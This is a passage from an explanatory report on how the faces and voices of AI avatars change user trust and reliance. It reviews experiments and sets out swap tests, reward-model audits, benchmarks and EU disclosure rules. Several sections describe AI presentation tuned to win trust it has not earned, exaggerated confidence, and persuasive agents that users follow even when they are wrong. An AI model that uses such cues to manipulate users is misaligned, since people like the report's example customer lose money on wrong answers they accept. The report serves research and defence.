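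The trusted-looking avatar might also have made users worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates fell from 30 points to 25, which seems to suggest so. But such gaps tend to shrink as acceptance approaches 100%, even if users are as discerning as before. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, allows for this. It assumes that each answer strikes the user as more or less convincing, that right answers are more convincing on average, and that the user accepts any answer above some threshold. If right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between the curves is

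$$d' = z(\text{share of right answers accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers accepted})$$

where $z$ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the neutral avatar, $d'$ is 0.52 + 0.25, or about 0.78. For the trusted-looking one, it is 1.04 − 0.25, which is also about 0.78. So in this example the face left users' discernment alone and lowered their threshold by about half a standard deviation.

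Mishra and colleagues found much the same pattern in real data, though with no avatar. They had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that agreement between these two verdicts was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

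Showing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and of wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%. By the formula above, $d'$ barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.30. The effect appeared only when the two verdicts agreed, so a cue with no validity had made people accept more advice of both kinds. Because most of the advice was right, overall accuracy rose by about two points, though not significantly. Someone measuring only accuracy could easily have concluded that the display improved people's judgment.

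Even the two acceptance rates can mislead, because some people would have given the same answer without any advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore records each person's own decision first, then looks only at cases where the AI disagreed. It defines over-reliance as switching to a wrong AI answer and under-reliance as failing to switch to a right one.

### Belief in statements next to a face

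The clearest evidence that a face can change what people believe comes from photographs of real people. In *Facial impression of trustworthiness biases statement credibility unless suppressed by facemask*, Marini, Paglieri and colleagues (2022) showed 159 Italians 48 faces with neutral expressions, half of which earlier raters had found especially trustworthy and half especially untrustworthy. Each face appeared alone for three seconds, then with a written statement that participants had ten seconds to judge true or false. Half of the statements were false, such as the claim that summers are warm because Earth is closer to the Sun.

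People who saw the full faces judged statements true 56.2% of the time next to trustworthy faces and 46.0% next to untrustworthy ones. The shift did not depend significantly on whether the statement was true. Over the 24 statements each participant saw next to a trustworthy face, that means believing two or three more, about as many false as true. Like the avatar in the worked example, the faces moved people's threshold.

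Marini and colleagues had expected the effect to be weaker for explanations, because explanations give people something to reason about. People did judge explanations more accurately than bare facts, but the faces influenced both judgments equally. The effect disappeared in a second group, who saw the same faces in surgical masks. Later, with no statement on the screen and no time limit, participants tried to recall whether each face had told the truth. They attributed more true statements to the trustworthy-looking faces, and masks made no significant difference to this result.

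These results probably set a rough upper limit on how much a company could gain by choosing one avatar over another. The faces came from the two ends of the scale, while a company would compare a pleasant face with a slightly more pleasant one. The researchers also chose statements that people could only guess at and gave them little time. But Ana doesn't know the fare rules either, and she had no more reason to doubt the avatar than the participants had to doubt a stranger's photograph.

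### Advice that people act on

The effects of an adviser's face mostly get smaller when people have to act on its advice. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) ran something close to the ideal swap test in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. They had 50 people compare ten robot faces and used the one that looked most competent and trustworthy. Then 98 students identified ships through a simulated periscope, helped by an adviser called SAM that was wrong half the time. Some students saw the chosen face and others saw a camera lens.

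The students rated the face as more humanlike, but the researchers found no evidence that it affected how much they trusted SAM, how accurately they accepted and rejected its advice, or how confident they felt when accepting it. The tone of SAM's voice did matter. For some students, SAM's pitch fell when the advice was right and rose on whichever part was wrong, so a rising pitch like the one Ana heard would have warned them of an error. These students trusted SAM more and used it more accurately than students who heard a monotone or random inflections.

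The experiment found no effect of the face, but with about 49 students per picture, it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation. SAM was also always right in clear weather and always wrong in fog, so students could learn from the view when to doubt it, whereas a customer asking an AI about a fare has no such clue.

Other experiments had similar results. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared panels of three AI advisers with and without a humanlike presentation, and found no significant difference in how much people relied on the advice or how accurately they decided. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on unsettling agents, includes an experiment in which the content of advice affected compliance more than how its source was depicted. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, another review, found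 mostly null or conditional results. In one of the studies it reviewed, giving an agent a voice that didn't match its appearance didn't affect trusting behavior.

A company that chooses its avatar by trust ratings may pick a less persuasive design. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment by Lee and Nass in which students saw the opinions of fictional participants presented in a plain text box, next to a stick figure, or by an animated character with facial expressions. Students rated the animated character as the most trustworthy and competent, but they conformed most to the opinions in the text box.

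Small effects can still add up. Carter and colleagues summarize a meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues of 25 studies from 1996 to 2005, in which adding a humanlike face explained about 2% of the variation in both ratings and behavior, a correlation of 0.14. If the outcome were accepting or rejecting advice, and people accepted half of it overall, that correlation would mean they accepted 57% with the face and 43% without. This difference would matter a good deal to an airline with a million customers. But Yee's team worried that participants may have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, and the faces were crude by today's standards.

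### A robot that gave random advice

People can also defer to an AI so readily that its appearance makes little further difference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people play a drone operator. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then tried to recall how one of them had been marked. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their minds before deciding whether to fire a missile.

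When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. If their first answers were equally accurate whether the robot went on to agree or disagree, these figures imply that its objections led them to give up about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones. They could tell correct objections from wrong ones to some extent because they had seen the images themselves.

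It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or projected on a screen. In a second experiment, with virtual robots, people trusted the most humanlike one modestly more than the least humanlike. This is one of the few signs that appearance alone can increase reliance on bad advice. But participants changed most of their answers whichever robot disagreed with them, so removing the humanlike features would have prevented only a small part of the harm.

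### Money entrusted to a voice

In experiments with money, voices seem to affect trust somewhat more than faces do. *If your device could smile* describes an investment game, a form of the trust game, played with a virtual agent. People entrusted more money to an agent whose voice sounded as if it were smiling. The agent returned money either generously or stingily, and players continued to entrust more to the smiling voice even after they had seen how the agent behaved.

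This result is more relevant than most to the worry about avatars, because the study measured what people did and some of the agents did not deserve their trust. However, people may rely less on a friendly voice when judging whether an answer is correct than when judging whether somebody is generous.

A familiar voice might have a similar effect. In *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray also used investment games, and found that a voice agent won trust by speaking in a clone of the participant's own voice. A company with a recording of Ana's calls could in principle clone her voice to win her trust.

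But people don't automatically transfer their opinion of someone to a character that speaks in that person's cloned voice. Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, gave an animated character the cloned voice of either someone participants knew or a stranger. The first study used a university lecturer and 17 students, and the second, which was preregistered, used two online content creators and 65 of their followers. Participants rated the real person from memory, then the character in each voice.

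In the second study, a familiar voice did not bring ratings of the character's trustworthiness, competence or likability significantly closer to those of the real person, although the first study had found an effect on likability. Only extraversion ratings moved significantly closer, and that result was marginal (p = 0.041, with no correction for testing several traits). Many participants commented on the character's stiff face, so a better avatar might have a larger effect.

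The null result also applies only to whether the character inherited the known person's reputation, good or bad. Kuch and colleagues did not test whether the familiar voice made people trust the character more, and participants did not have to act on anything the character told them.

### Ratings and intentions

Several recent studies seem to show that humanlike design makes people less cautious, but they did not measure behavior. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports an October 2026 study from the University of Kansas. Researchers surveyed 277 users of voice assistants and fitted a statistical model to their answers. People who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and had less intention to stop using it. In the model, humanlike qualities were linked to perceived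 risk only through enjoyment.

Andrew Chen, one of the researchers, says that people tend to "forget about the security risk" when the voice is friendlier. That may well be true, but a one-time survey can't establish it. People who already like their assistant may describe it as more human, and people who worry about security may enjoy it less. The study also didn't record whether anyone shared more private information or skipped a security setting.

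*Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026) tested AI interviewers that were real-time avatars from HeyGen, which are much closer to what a company would use today. In the study, 215 people had a short spoken interview for a customer support job. The avatar was a Black or white man or woman, and matched the applicant in race, gender, both or neither. Every applicant then got the same rejection.

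Matching the avatar's race and gender to the applicant's had no significant effect on trust, which averaged about 5.5 out of 7 in every group, but it did affect how applicants felt about being turned down. They rated the influence of their ethnicity on their treatment at 2.19 out of 5 when the avatar was of another race and 1.82 when it was of the same race. They thought the outcome less fair when the avatar shared only their race or only their gender than when it shared both or neither, which few theories would predict. Applicants also trusted the competence of Black avatars slightly more than that of white ones. With so many comparisons, one or two of these findings could be due to chance.

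The study by Lau and colleagues is relevant to reliance because it shows that a trust questionnaire can miss other effects of a face. It did not test reliance on advice, since the applicants gave answers and received a verdict but never had advice to accept or reject.

A voice can also be more likable without seeming more competent. In *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions*, Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) had 146 students listen to voices cloned from real people. Students who heard an outgoing woman's voice liked it more than others liked a reserved woman's voice, but did not rate it as significantly more intelligent. There was no such difference between the men's voices, and students did not prefer voices that matched their own personality. If people rely on an adviser because they think it is competent, a likable voice may increase reliance less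 than a company hopes.

Liking might matter more when the decision is personal. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes a study in which people were more willing to switch an investment choice on their romantic partner's advice than on an AI's. Emotional trust predicted switching much better than trust in the adviser's competence did. A second study, with 298 people, tried to close the gap by making the AI seem more human. PsyPost reports that this can raise trust in the AI to the level of trust in a partner.

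### Does feedback wear the effect away?

First impressions may not matter much if users soon learn how reliable the system is, and some evidence supports this. In the trust games by Rezlescu's team, players gave much less extra money to people with trustworthy-looking faces once they knew how those people had behaved before. Carter and colleagues describe a study in which novices put more trust in robots with humanlike head movements until they understood what the robots could do.

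Other results are less reassuring. The smiling voice kept its advantage in the investment game. In *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016), participants received steadily less reliable advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. They lost trust in the humanlike agents more slowly, especially when they were more uncertain. These differences largely disappeared when the agents tried to repair trust in a humanlike way. Other researchers later repeated the basic design with 60 people and found little evidence that humanlike agents keep trust for longer, so the finding may not be robust.

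In all of these cases, people had some way to learn how the agent had performed, but users of a support agent often don't. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using text chats without an avatar. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an answer. In the first four chats, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong.

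People who learned the correct answer after each chat came to follow a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive in that condition. Participants without feedback apparently could not tell from the conversations alone that a model had misled them every time.

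Many students followed the model's advice even after feedback showed it making mistakes. In the first experiment, 123 students finished with the question they had felt least sure about. Those who had just seen the model get four answers in a row wrong adopted its answer 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance, though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

Partial feedback can make an AI seem more accurate than it is. Suppose the airline's agent is wrong 20 times in 100, but customers discover only a quarter of the errors because most never claim a refund. The agent would look 95% accurate to them, when it is actually 80% accurate. Ana discovered the error only when the airline refused her claim, and by then she had lost the refund. When people discover errors late or not at all, first impressions have more influence, though no experiment described here tested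 whether a trusted face widens the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

Jones and colleagues also found that reliance usually started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In another experiment, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. The models had no face, so an avatar may have less room to increase reliance than its designers expect, at least for questions like these.

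### When extra trust helps

More trust helps if people are rejecting too much good advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that such underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance and has been studied less. In the used-car experiment, people rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of cases, made up of 20.8% where the advice was right and 9.7% where it was wrong. They were right between 62% and 67% of the time, depending on the display, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice.

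A trusted face might have helped those participants, even if it gave no indication of which advice was right. But it will not help everyone equally. The next table applies the threshold shift from the worked example to three kinds of user, all equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The agent is right on 80 of 100 answers.

| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Extra right answers used | Extra wrong answers used | Face helps if an error costs less than |
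|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 50% → 69% | 22% → 39% | 15.6 | 3.5 | 4.4 times a right answer's gain |
| In between | 70% → 85% | 40% → 60% | 12 | 4 | 3 times |
| Trusting | 95% → 98% | 81% → 92% | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 times |

A trusting user like Ana already accepts nearly every right answer, so almost half of the extra answers she accepts because of the avatar's face are wrong. A skeptical user like Ben, who looked up the fare rules, accepts more than four extra right answers for each extra wrong one. Ben may be underusing an agent that is usually right, and a friendlier avatar could save him some time.

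Which kind of user is more common seems to depend on the task. The car buyers had their own opinions about prices and trusted the AI less than they should have. The students in Jones's experiments were often guessing, and most of them deferred to the model from the first question. People usually ask a support agent about things they don't know, so they are probably more like the students. An airline that knew only that its new avatar had raised acceptance could not tell whether the avatar had mostly won over users like Ben or made users like Ana more credulous.

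## How can avatars be designed and tested so that trust follows reliability?

If the airline gave its avatar a less trustworthy-looking face, Ana would probably accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. To help her tell them apart, the airline has to give her a cue that depends on whether the answer is right.

In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) call a trust cue "warranted" if the company uses it truthfully, it reflects something that makes the system trustworthy, and it leads users to trust the system about as much as they should. A smile on a relay avatar is not warranted because it reflects nothing about the model. An accuracy figure describes the model but can still mislead users who are impressed by any number.

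| Design | What it could tell users about | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No humanlike face | Nothing | Users lose a presentation that some prefer |
| Appearance fixed before tuning | Nothing | Slightly lower approval |
| Expression or tone tied to confidence | The current answer | The model has to estimate its own errors well |
| Published track record | Average accuracy | Someone has to check hundreds of answers |
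| Avatar chosen by the user | Nothing | Very little |

### Removing the face, or fixing it first

Designers can remove an avatar's smile and rising pitch by leaving out its face and voice. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) describes an experiment in which 2,165 Americans used a simulated AI system. Those who both read and heard its replies found it more humanlike than those who only read them.

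The gain in good decisions would probably be small, however. Most experiments on advice found that a face had little effect on reliance, and in one of them students conformed most to opinions shown in a plain text box. Jones and colleagues found that a language model with no face was much more persuasive when it discussed a question in text than when participants saw only a line stating its answer. An airline that dropped the avatar but kept the chat would therefore keep much of its persuasive effect, and customers who have trouble reading would be worse off.

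Alternatively, the airline could lock the avatar's face and voice before tuning everything else. Tuning can't select for features that never vary. By the earlier arithmetic, holding one cue steady reduces the gain in approval by only about 6%. But the airline must choose the face by some rule unrelated to approval, such as drawing it at random from a varied library. If it tries a hundred faces and locks the one that sells best, it has already made the kind of selection that locking was meant to prevent. Tuning could also still change expression and timing unless the airline locked those too, which would make the avatar stiff. There seems to be no published test of whether this approach changes reliance, so the case for it rests on how tuning works.

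### Letting doubt show

An expression becomes a valid cue if the developer ties it to a tested estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. In the periscope experiment described earlier, a voice whose pitch rose on errors helped students use the advice more accurately, though newer evidence is less encouraging.

In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) had 40 Swedish high-school students discuss eight true-or-false questions about electric circuits with a humanlike robot. When the robot acted uncertain, it spoke 10% more slowly, paused, tilted its head and half closed its eyes. When it acted certain, it spoke 10% faster, raised its eyebrows and used phrases such as "I'm positive". Students who first disagreed with the robot switched to its answer 94.4% of the time when it acted certain, 82.6% when it was neutral and 71.4% when it acted uncertain.

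These percentages come from only 55 disagreements and are consistent with counts of 17 out of 18, 19 out of 23 and 10 out of 14. The robot was right on every question where its apparent certainty varied, so acting uncertain only made students reject right answers. On the two questions where it was wrong, it always acted neutral, and students who had disagreed gave in 34 times out of 45.

Suppose an avatar that acts uncertain would also have reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 94.4% to 71.4%. The airline's agent gets 80 of 100 answers right and marks 30 as doubtful, 15 of them right and 15 wrong. If the avatar acts uncertain only on those 30, users accept about 3.5 fewer wrong answers and 3.5 fewer right ones than if it always acted certain. At the earlier prices of $200 for an accepted error and $5 for a right answer, customers save about $690 from the avoided errors and lose about $17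 from the rejected right answers. If the avatar acted uncertain about everything, they would accept 4.6 fewer wrong answers but about 18 fewer right ones.

So the benefit comes mostly from showing doubt selectively. Even then, users would accept about 15 of the 20 wrong answers, which suggests that tone and expression aren't enough on their own. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording lowered acceptance without making people more accurate. In another study it describes, confidence information didn't improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. Ana would have the same problem, since she doesn't know the fare rules either. When the agent is unsure, it should sound unsure and also show the relevant rule on her screen.

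Developers also need to check that users notice the doubt. González-Oliveras and colleagues had 59 people rate short clips of the robot from 1 (highly uncertain) to 7 (highly certain). The uncertain version averaged 2.86, the neutral one 4.45 and the certain one 5.50, so people saw even the neutral version as slightly certain. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) notes that most methods for showing doubt in robots use only a single gesture, a single probability or an on-off signal. An avatar would need several levels of doubt that users can tell apart to convey the difference between a 60% chance and a 90% chance.

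*Learning to Trust* (2026) describes a good way to test whether users can learn such a code. Participants saw an AI's confidence as a number and predicted whether its answer was right. The AI was right half the time, so people could beat chance only by learning what its confidence meant. For one group, the researchers reversed the signal, so that low confidence meant the answer was more likely to be right. A developer could run the same experiment with an avatar's frown instead of the number.

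A company may fear that customers will trust it less if its avatar shows doubt. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) reports a study in which a self-driving vehicle showed pedestrians how confident it was. The pedestrians trusted it more when it displayed high confidence. In interviews, 12 participants said they would trust a vehicle more if it communicated its uncertainty, and eight said they would trust it less. The company would presumably lose some trust on doubtful answers, where customers should trust the avatar less.

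A more serious argument against honest doubt comes from research, cited in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), in which making a model appear more confident than it was improved people's final decisions. This can happen when people reject too much good advice, as the used-car buyers did. But a company that exaggerates its agent's confidence also exaggerates it to people like Ana, who already accept nearly everything.

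### Track records and user choice

The same paper cites research in which people's trust depended more on a model's stated and observed accuracy than on its confidence in each prediction. This suggests that an avatar's track record could affect users' trust more than its expressions do.

But a good record can also lead people to believe a model when it is wrong. In the experiment where Jones and colleagues told people the correct answer after each chat, a model that had been right four times in a row persuaded people on the final question 95% of the time, compared with 80% for a model that had been right twice. When the model with the perfect record argued for a false answer, it persuaded people 96% of the time, though only 24 people were in that position. They had learned about the model's average accuracy from its record and applied it to an answer that happened to be wrong.

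An airline could reduce this problem by showing a separate accuracy record for each kind of question. Its agent might be right 99% of the time about baggage but 80% of the time about refunds on discounted fares. Checking costs money, because estimating an accuracy of around 95% to within two percentage points takes about 460 checked answers for each kind of question.

Liao and Sundar recommend that the industry favor "expensive" trust cues, such as independent audits and certification, because the expense makes them harder for a dishonest company to fake. They warn, however, that small companies may not be able to afford them. They also suggest showing performance information when someone starts using a system, because people anchor on what they learn first.

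Letting users choose the avatar does much less for reliability. Ana would probably pick a face she trusts, and the choice itself may add to her trust. Liao and Sundar describe earlier work by Sundar in which the ability to customize a technology triggers a "control heuristic" that affects how much people trust it. They count customization among the expensive cues, but that makes sense only when it is hard to provide, and a menu of faces is easy to provide. Personalization can also backfire. In an experiment with 228 people in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, participants found an avatar with their own face eerier than one with a stranger's face or a voice alone. It would be more useful to let Ana choose how readily the agent warns her that it may be wrong.

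An agent could also adapt its arguments to how much each user trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* tested a language model that gave distrustful users a reason for its answer and trusting users a reason for a different answer, when it had one. Over-reliance among trusting users fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and under-reliance among distrustful users fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. Few designs help both groups. But the system has to know how much each user trusts it, and a company could use the same information to persuade trusting users of anything.

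### Changing the user instead

If people learned to ignore faces, designers would have less to exploit. Jaeger, Todorov and colleagues (2020), in *Can we reduce facial biases?*, tried to teach people to do this. Participants judged ten fictitious small-claims cases, each with photographs of the two parties, one altered to look trustworthy and the other untrustworthy. Without any intervention, participants judged untrustworthy-looking defendants guilty 54.5% of the time and trustworthy-looking ones 47.7%.

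In one experiment with 979 people, some participants first read a text of about 300 words explaining that impressions of faces are often inaccurate. Others also tried to pick the convicted felon from ten pairs of faces and learned that they had done no better than guessing. Both groups agreed slightly less than the control group that faces reveal personality, with averages of 3.59 and 3.50 out of 7, compared with 3.80. But their verdicts were about as biased as the control group's. The gap in guilty verdicts was 7.8 points in the control group, 11.3 among those who only read the text and 6.7 among those who also did the exercise, and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

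A second experiment, with 975 people, hid the photographs until participants had reached a first verdict. Participants kept about 90% of these verdicts. Of the verdicts they changed after seeing the faces, 84% changed to match the stereotype. The gap rose to 18.4 points, compared with 5.4 in the control group. Asking people to reflect for 30 seconds first made little difference. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the photographs were relevant because they were the only new information.

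These results suggest that a notice telling customers that the avatar's looks are unrelated to its accuracy may not work well. They also suggest that showing Ana the written answer before bringing in the avatar could backfire, though unlike the participants, she would not have to commit to a decision in between.

Training that targets people's associations has been more successful. Chua and Freeman, in *Facial Stereotype Bias Is Mitigated by Training*, showed people 20 faces, each with a sentence about something the person had done. Trustworthy-looking faces came with untrustworthy behavior 80% of the time, and vice versa. A control group saw names instead of behavior. After 60 short trials, everyone played a trust game with new faces. Out of each dollar, the control group sent trustworthy-looking partners about 10 cents more than untrustworthy-looking ones when the faces were computer-generated,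 and 14 cents more when they were real. In the trained groups, these differences fell to about half a cent and one cent.

The training also reduced bias in a mock hiring task and in a test of people's automatic reactions. Across six studies, the average effect was 0.53 standard deviations, which is large for such a short exercise. In *Reducing Facial Stereotype Bias in Consequential Social Judgments*, Hong, Chua and Freeman (2023) extended the training to criminal sentencing. Untrained people's judgments of photographs predicted which real inmates had been sentenced to death rather than life in prison, and training weakened that link. The follow-up involved 1,400 volunteers, according to Columbia University's *Jurors Recommend Death Penalty Based on Looks*.

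Nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Chua and Freeman tested people immediately after training, and they note that the effects of similar laboratory training against racial bias tend to wear off within three or four days. Both papers used only White men's faces. The training also teaches people one false pattern to cancel another, so it doesn't help them find honest partners. Customers are also unlikely to complete 60 training trials before asking an avatar about a refund.

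It may be better to teach people about AI. In *The Decision to Verify*, people agreed more with a warm chatbot than with a neutral one when it was wrong, but chatbot literacy improved their accuracy on those questions. Using AI a lot is not the same as understanding it, and in the robot study, students with above-average experience of language models went along with the robot's wrong answers 71% more than the others.

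### How to run a swap test

Whatever design the airline chooses, it needs to find out how the avatar affects reliance. Suppose the airline wants to replace its current avatar with a new one.

1. Fix the answers. The airline records one set of answers and uses the same words for both avatars. In a unified system like Griffin, it would have to re-create the same words with each avatar.
2. Include known errors. The best ones are mistakes that the agent has really made, because invented errors may be easier to spot. Perhaps half the answers should be wrong, even if the real agent errs far less often, or the test will contain too few errors to measure.
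3. Vary only the avatar. A computer assigns participants to avatars at random, and the airline keeps the loudness, picture quality and response time the same. To learn which cue matters, it has to change one at a time.
4. Measure what people do. Participants earn money for correct decisions and can either act on an answer or spend time looking up the rule. The airline records how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.
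5. Set the limit beforehand. For example, the airline might decide that the new avatar may raise acceptance of wrong answers by no more than five percentage points. It should also limit how far acceptance of right answers may fall.
6. Pass the avatar only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase lies below the limit.

The last step is needed because a small test can find "no significant difference" even when an avatar causes a large increase in accepted errors. With 100 people per avatar, each judging one wrong answer, the confidence interval extends about 14 percentage points either side of the measured difference.

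If each person judges one wrong answer from one avatar, the number needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

where $p$ is the share of wrong answers that people accept and $\Delta$ is the limit. The 7.85 gives a harmless avatar an 80% chance of passing. The test is more efficient if each person judges several errors from both avatars. Jaeger and colleagues calculated that 325 people judging ten cases each gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six points. The last column of the table scales that figure to other limits.

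| Limit on extra wrong answers accepted | Total people, one wrong answer each ($p$ = 50%) | Total people, ten wrong answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 790 | 120 |
| 5 points | 3,100 | 470 |
| 3 points | 8,700 | 1,300 |
| 2 points | 20,000 | 2,900 |

The advantage of the larger design is that each person meets only one avatar, as a customer would. With 3,100 people, the interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the estimate. If the new avatar raised acceptance of wrong answers by two points, the interval would run from −1.5 to 5.5. The result wouldn't be statistically significant, but the avatar would still fail. The smaller design needs a large pool of errors, because if it used only ten questions and they were unusual, recruiting more people wouldn't fix the problem.

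The limit should depend on what errors cost. If the agent answers a million questions a year and gets 95% right, a five-point rise in the share of wrong answers that customers accept means 2,500 more accepted errors. At $200 each, customers would lose $500,000. The airline might reasonably decide that five points is too many.

After launch, the airline could continue the test by assigning avatars at random and checking a sample of answers later. This would provide a lot of data without planting errors. The airline should analyze skeptical and trusting customers separately, and compare any personalized avatar with a standard one, since an average could hide harm to people like Ana.

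Liao and Sundar describe a complementary test, which varies the quality of the system and measures whether people's trust changes with it. The airline could show two groups the same avatar but give one group answers from a model that is right 95% of the time and the other answers from a model that is right 60% of the time. If both groups rely on their agent equally, their trust isn't following reliability, and changing the avatar's face won't fix that.

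### How to audit the reward

Developers run a swap test on a finished avatar, but they can look for problems earlier by auditing the preference model that supplies the reward, much as Mannering's team did with photographs. They take several hundred clips, use software to change one cue at a time, such as by strengthening the smile or raising the pitch of the last word, and check whether the model's score changes.

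Even a small change in the score can matter. Suppose strengthening the smile by one standard deviation raises the score by 0.05. Under the earlier formula, tuning with $\beta = 0.1$ would shift the average smile by half a standard deviation. If the change in score varies from clip to clip with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 785 pairs of clips would give an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.05. The audit costs little because it needs no human judges.

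An audit should compare scores before and after specific changes. Changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the background, slightly shows how much the score moves for no good reason. Changing "fourteen days" to "seven days" shows whether facts affect the reward at all. Auditors should also test combinations of cues, since pitch alone has no consistent effect on trust. One study that Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues reviewed linked a lower pitch range together with a longer time delay in the sound to less trust in a voice assistant.

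Editing cues separately will miss indirect effects, such as the smiles that come with good lip synchronization. Developers can find these effects by measuring how each cue correlates with the score across unedited clips. The audit shows only what the reward favors, so developers still need a swap test to learn whether users trust the result and whether they then accept more errors.

### What existing benchmarks cover

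The best-known public benchmarks of manipulative and humanlike behavior score text. DarkBench (2025) sends written prompts to chatbots and checks the replies for patterns such as sycophancy and attempts to keep users talking. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) has a simulated user chat with a model and counts humanlike behaviors in its replies. Both would give Ana's avatar and Ben's the same score, because they used the same words.

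Speech leaderboards and HeyGen's evaluations cover voices and faces, but they measure preference, naturalness or technical quality, so an avatar that wins undeserved trust could score very well on them. A fairly simple benchmark could test for undeserved trust by having each vendor's avatar deliver the same set of answers, some with known errors, and publishing how often people accepted the right ones and the wrong ones.

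### Does a swap test need a neutral avatar?

Every avatar needs a face and a voice, and each will make people a little more or less trusting. Even the robot's neutral manner seemed slightly certain. It may seem arbitrary to say that a face wins "too much" trust, since there is no neutral face to compare it with.

The objection is right that no face is neutral, but a swap test doesn't need a neutral face because it compares the options the airline has. The natural way to see what tuning has done is to compare the tuned avatar with the same avatar before tuning. When choosing from a library, the airline can compare each face with the average for the whole set.

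These comparisons are relative, so every avatar in the library could still be too persuasive. For an absolute standard, the airline can ask what customers would do if they knew how reliable the agent was. At the earlier prices of $5 and $200, it pays to rely on an answer without checking only when its chance of being right is above 200/205, or about 97.6%. If the agent is right about refunds 95% of the time and gives no sign of which answers are doubtful, customers should look up the rule every time. If most of them don't, they are trusting the agent too much, whichever face it has.

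Liao and Sundar accept that some irrelevant cues are unavoidable. They suggest making these cues less prominent while users form first impressions, reminding users where the design came from, or directing attention to more relevant cues. Directing attention seems the most promising, because Jaeger's participants gained little from being told about their bias. The airline could shrink the avatar to a corner of the screen and put the fare rule, with its seven-day limit, where Ana will see it.

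## What do laws and developers' rules say about avatars that win trust by appearance?

Ana lost money because the airline's agent gave her a wrong answer, and a company can be liable for that whatever its agent looks like. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The rules are harder to apply to an avatar that gives no false information.

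Suppose the airline's avatar also sells flexible tickets for an extra $40. It says it is an AI, and everything it says about the tickets is true. But the airline tested a hundred combinations of face and voice on its customers and kept the one that sold the most. The average avatar in the test sells the flexible ticket to 10% of customers, and the winner sells it to 12%. Over a million customers, the winner makes 20,000 extra sales, worth $800,000. About one in six of its buyers would have declined the offer from an average avatar. Nobody can tell which buyers those are, and some of them will be glad they bought the ticket.

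Rules on AI and on selling contain four separate duties that might apply.

| Duty | Where it appears | Does the ticket-selling avatar breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Say that it is an AI | EU AI Act, Article 50; California's companion chatbot law | No |
| Don't deceive | EU and US consumer law | Probably not |
| Don't exploit weaknesses | EU AI Act, Article 5; US law on unfair practices | Probably not |
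| Don't invite more trust than is warranted | Stated aims of Article 50; some developers' rules for their models | Yes, but no law described here forbids it |

### Saying that it is an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can do so authoritatively. The provider, the company that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction. A line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" isn't enough.

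One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders to be necessary where people are more likely to be misled, such as in financial advice and complaints handling. The same avatar might therefore need more reminders when it handles Ana's refund than when it sells her a ticket.

Providers can skip the notice if the system is obviously an AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". Tavus's Griffin, which 48% of participants took for a real person, would not qualify.

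Realistic avatars may also count as deep fakes, which the deployer (here the airline) must label. The Act defines a deep fake as AI content that resembles "existing" persons, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission takes "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, and it explicitly mentions realistic AI-generated avatars. Under this reading, the airline can't avoid the label by inventing a face, but the reading is broad and a court might not accept it.

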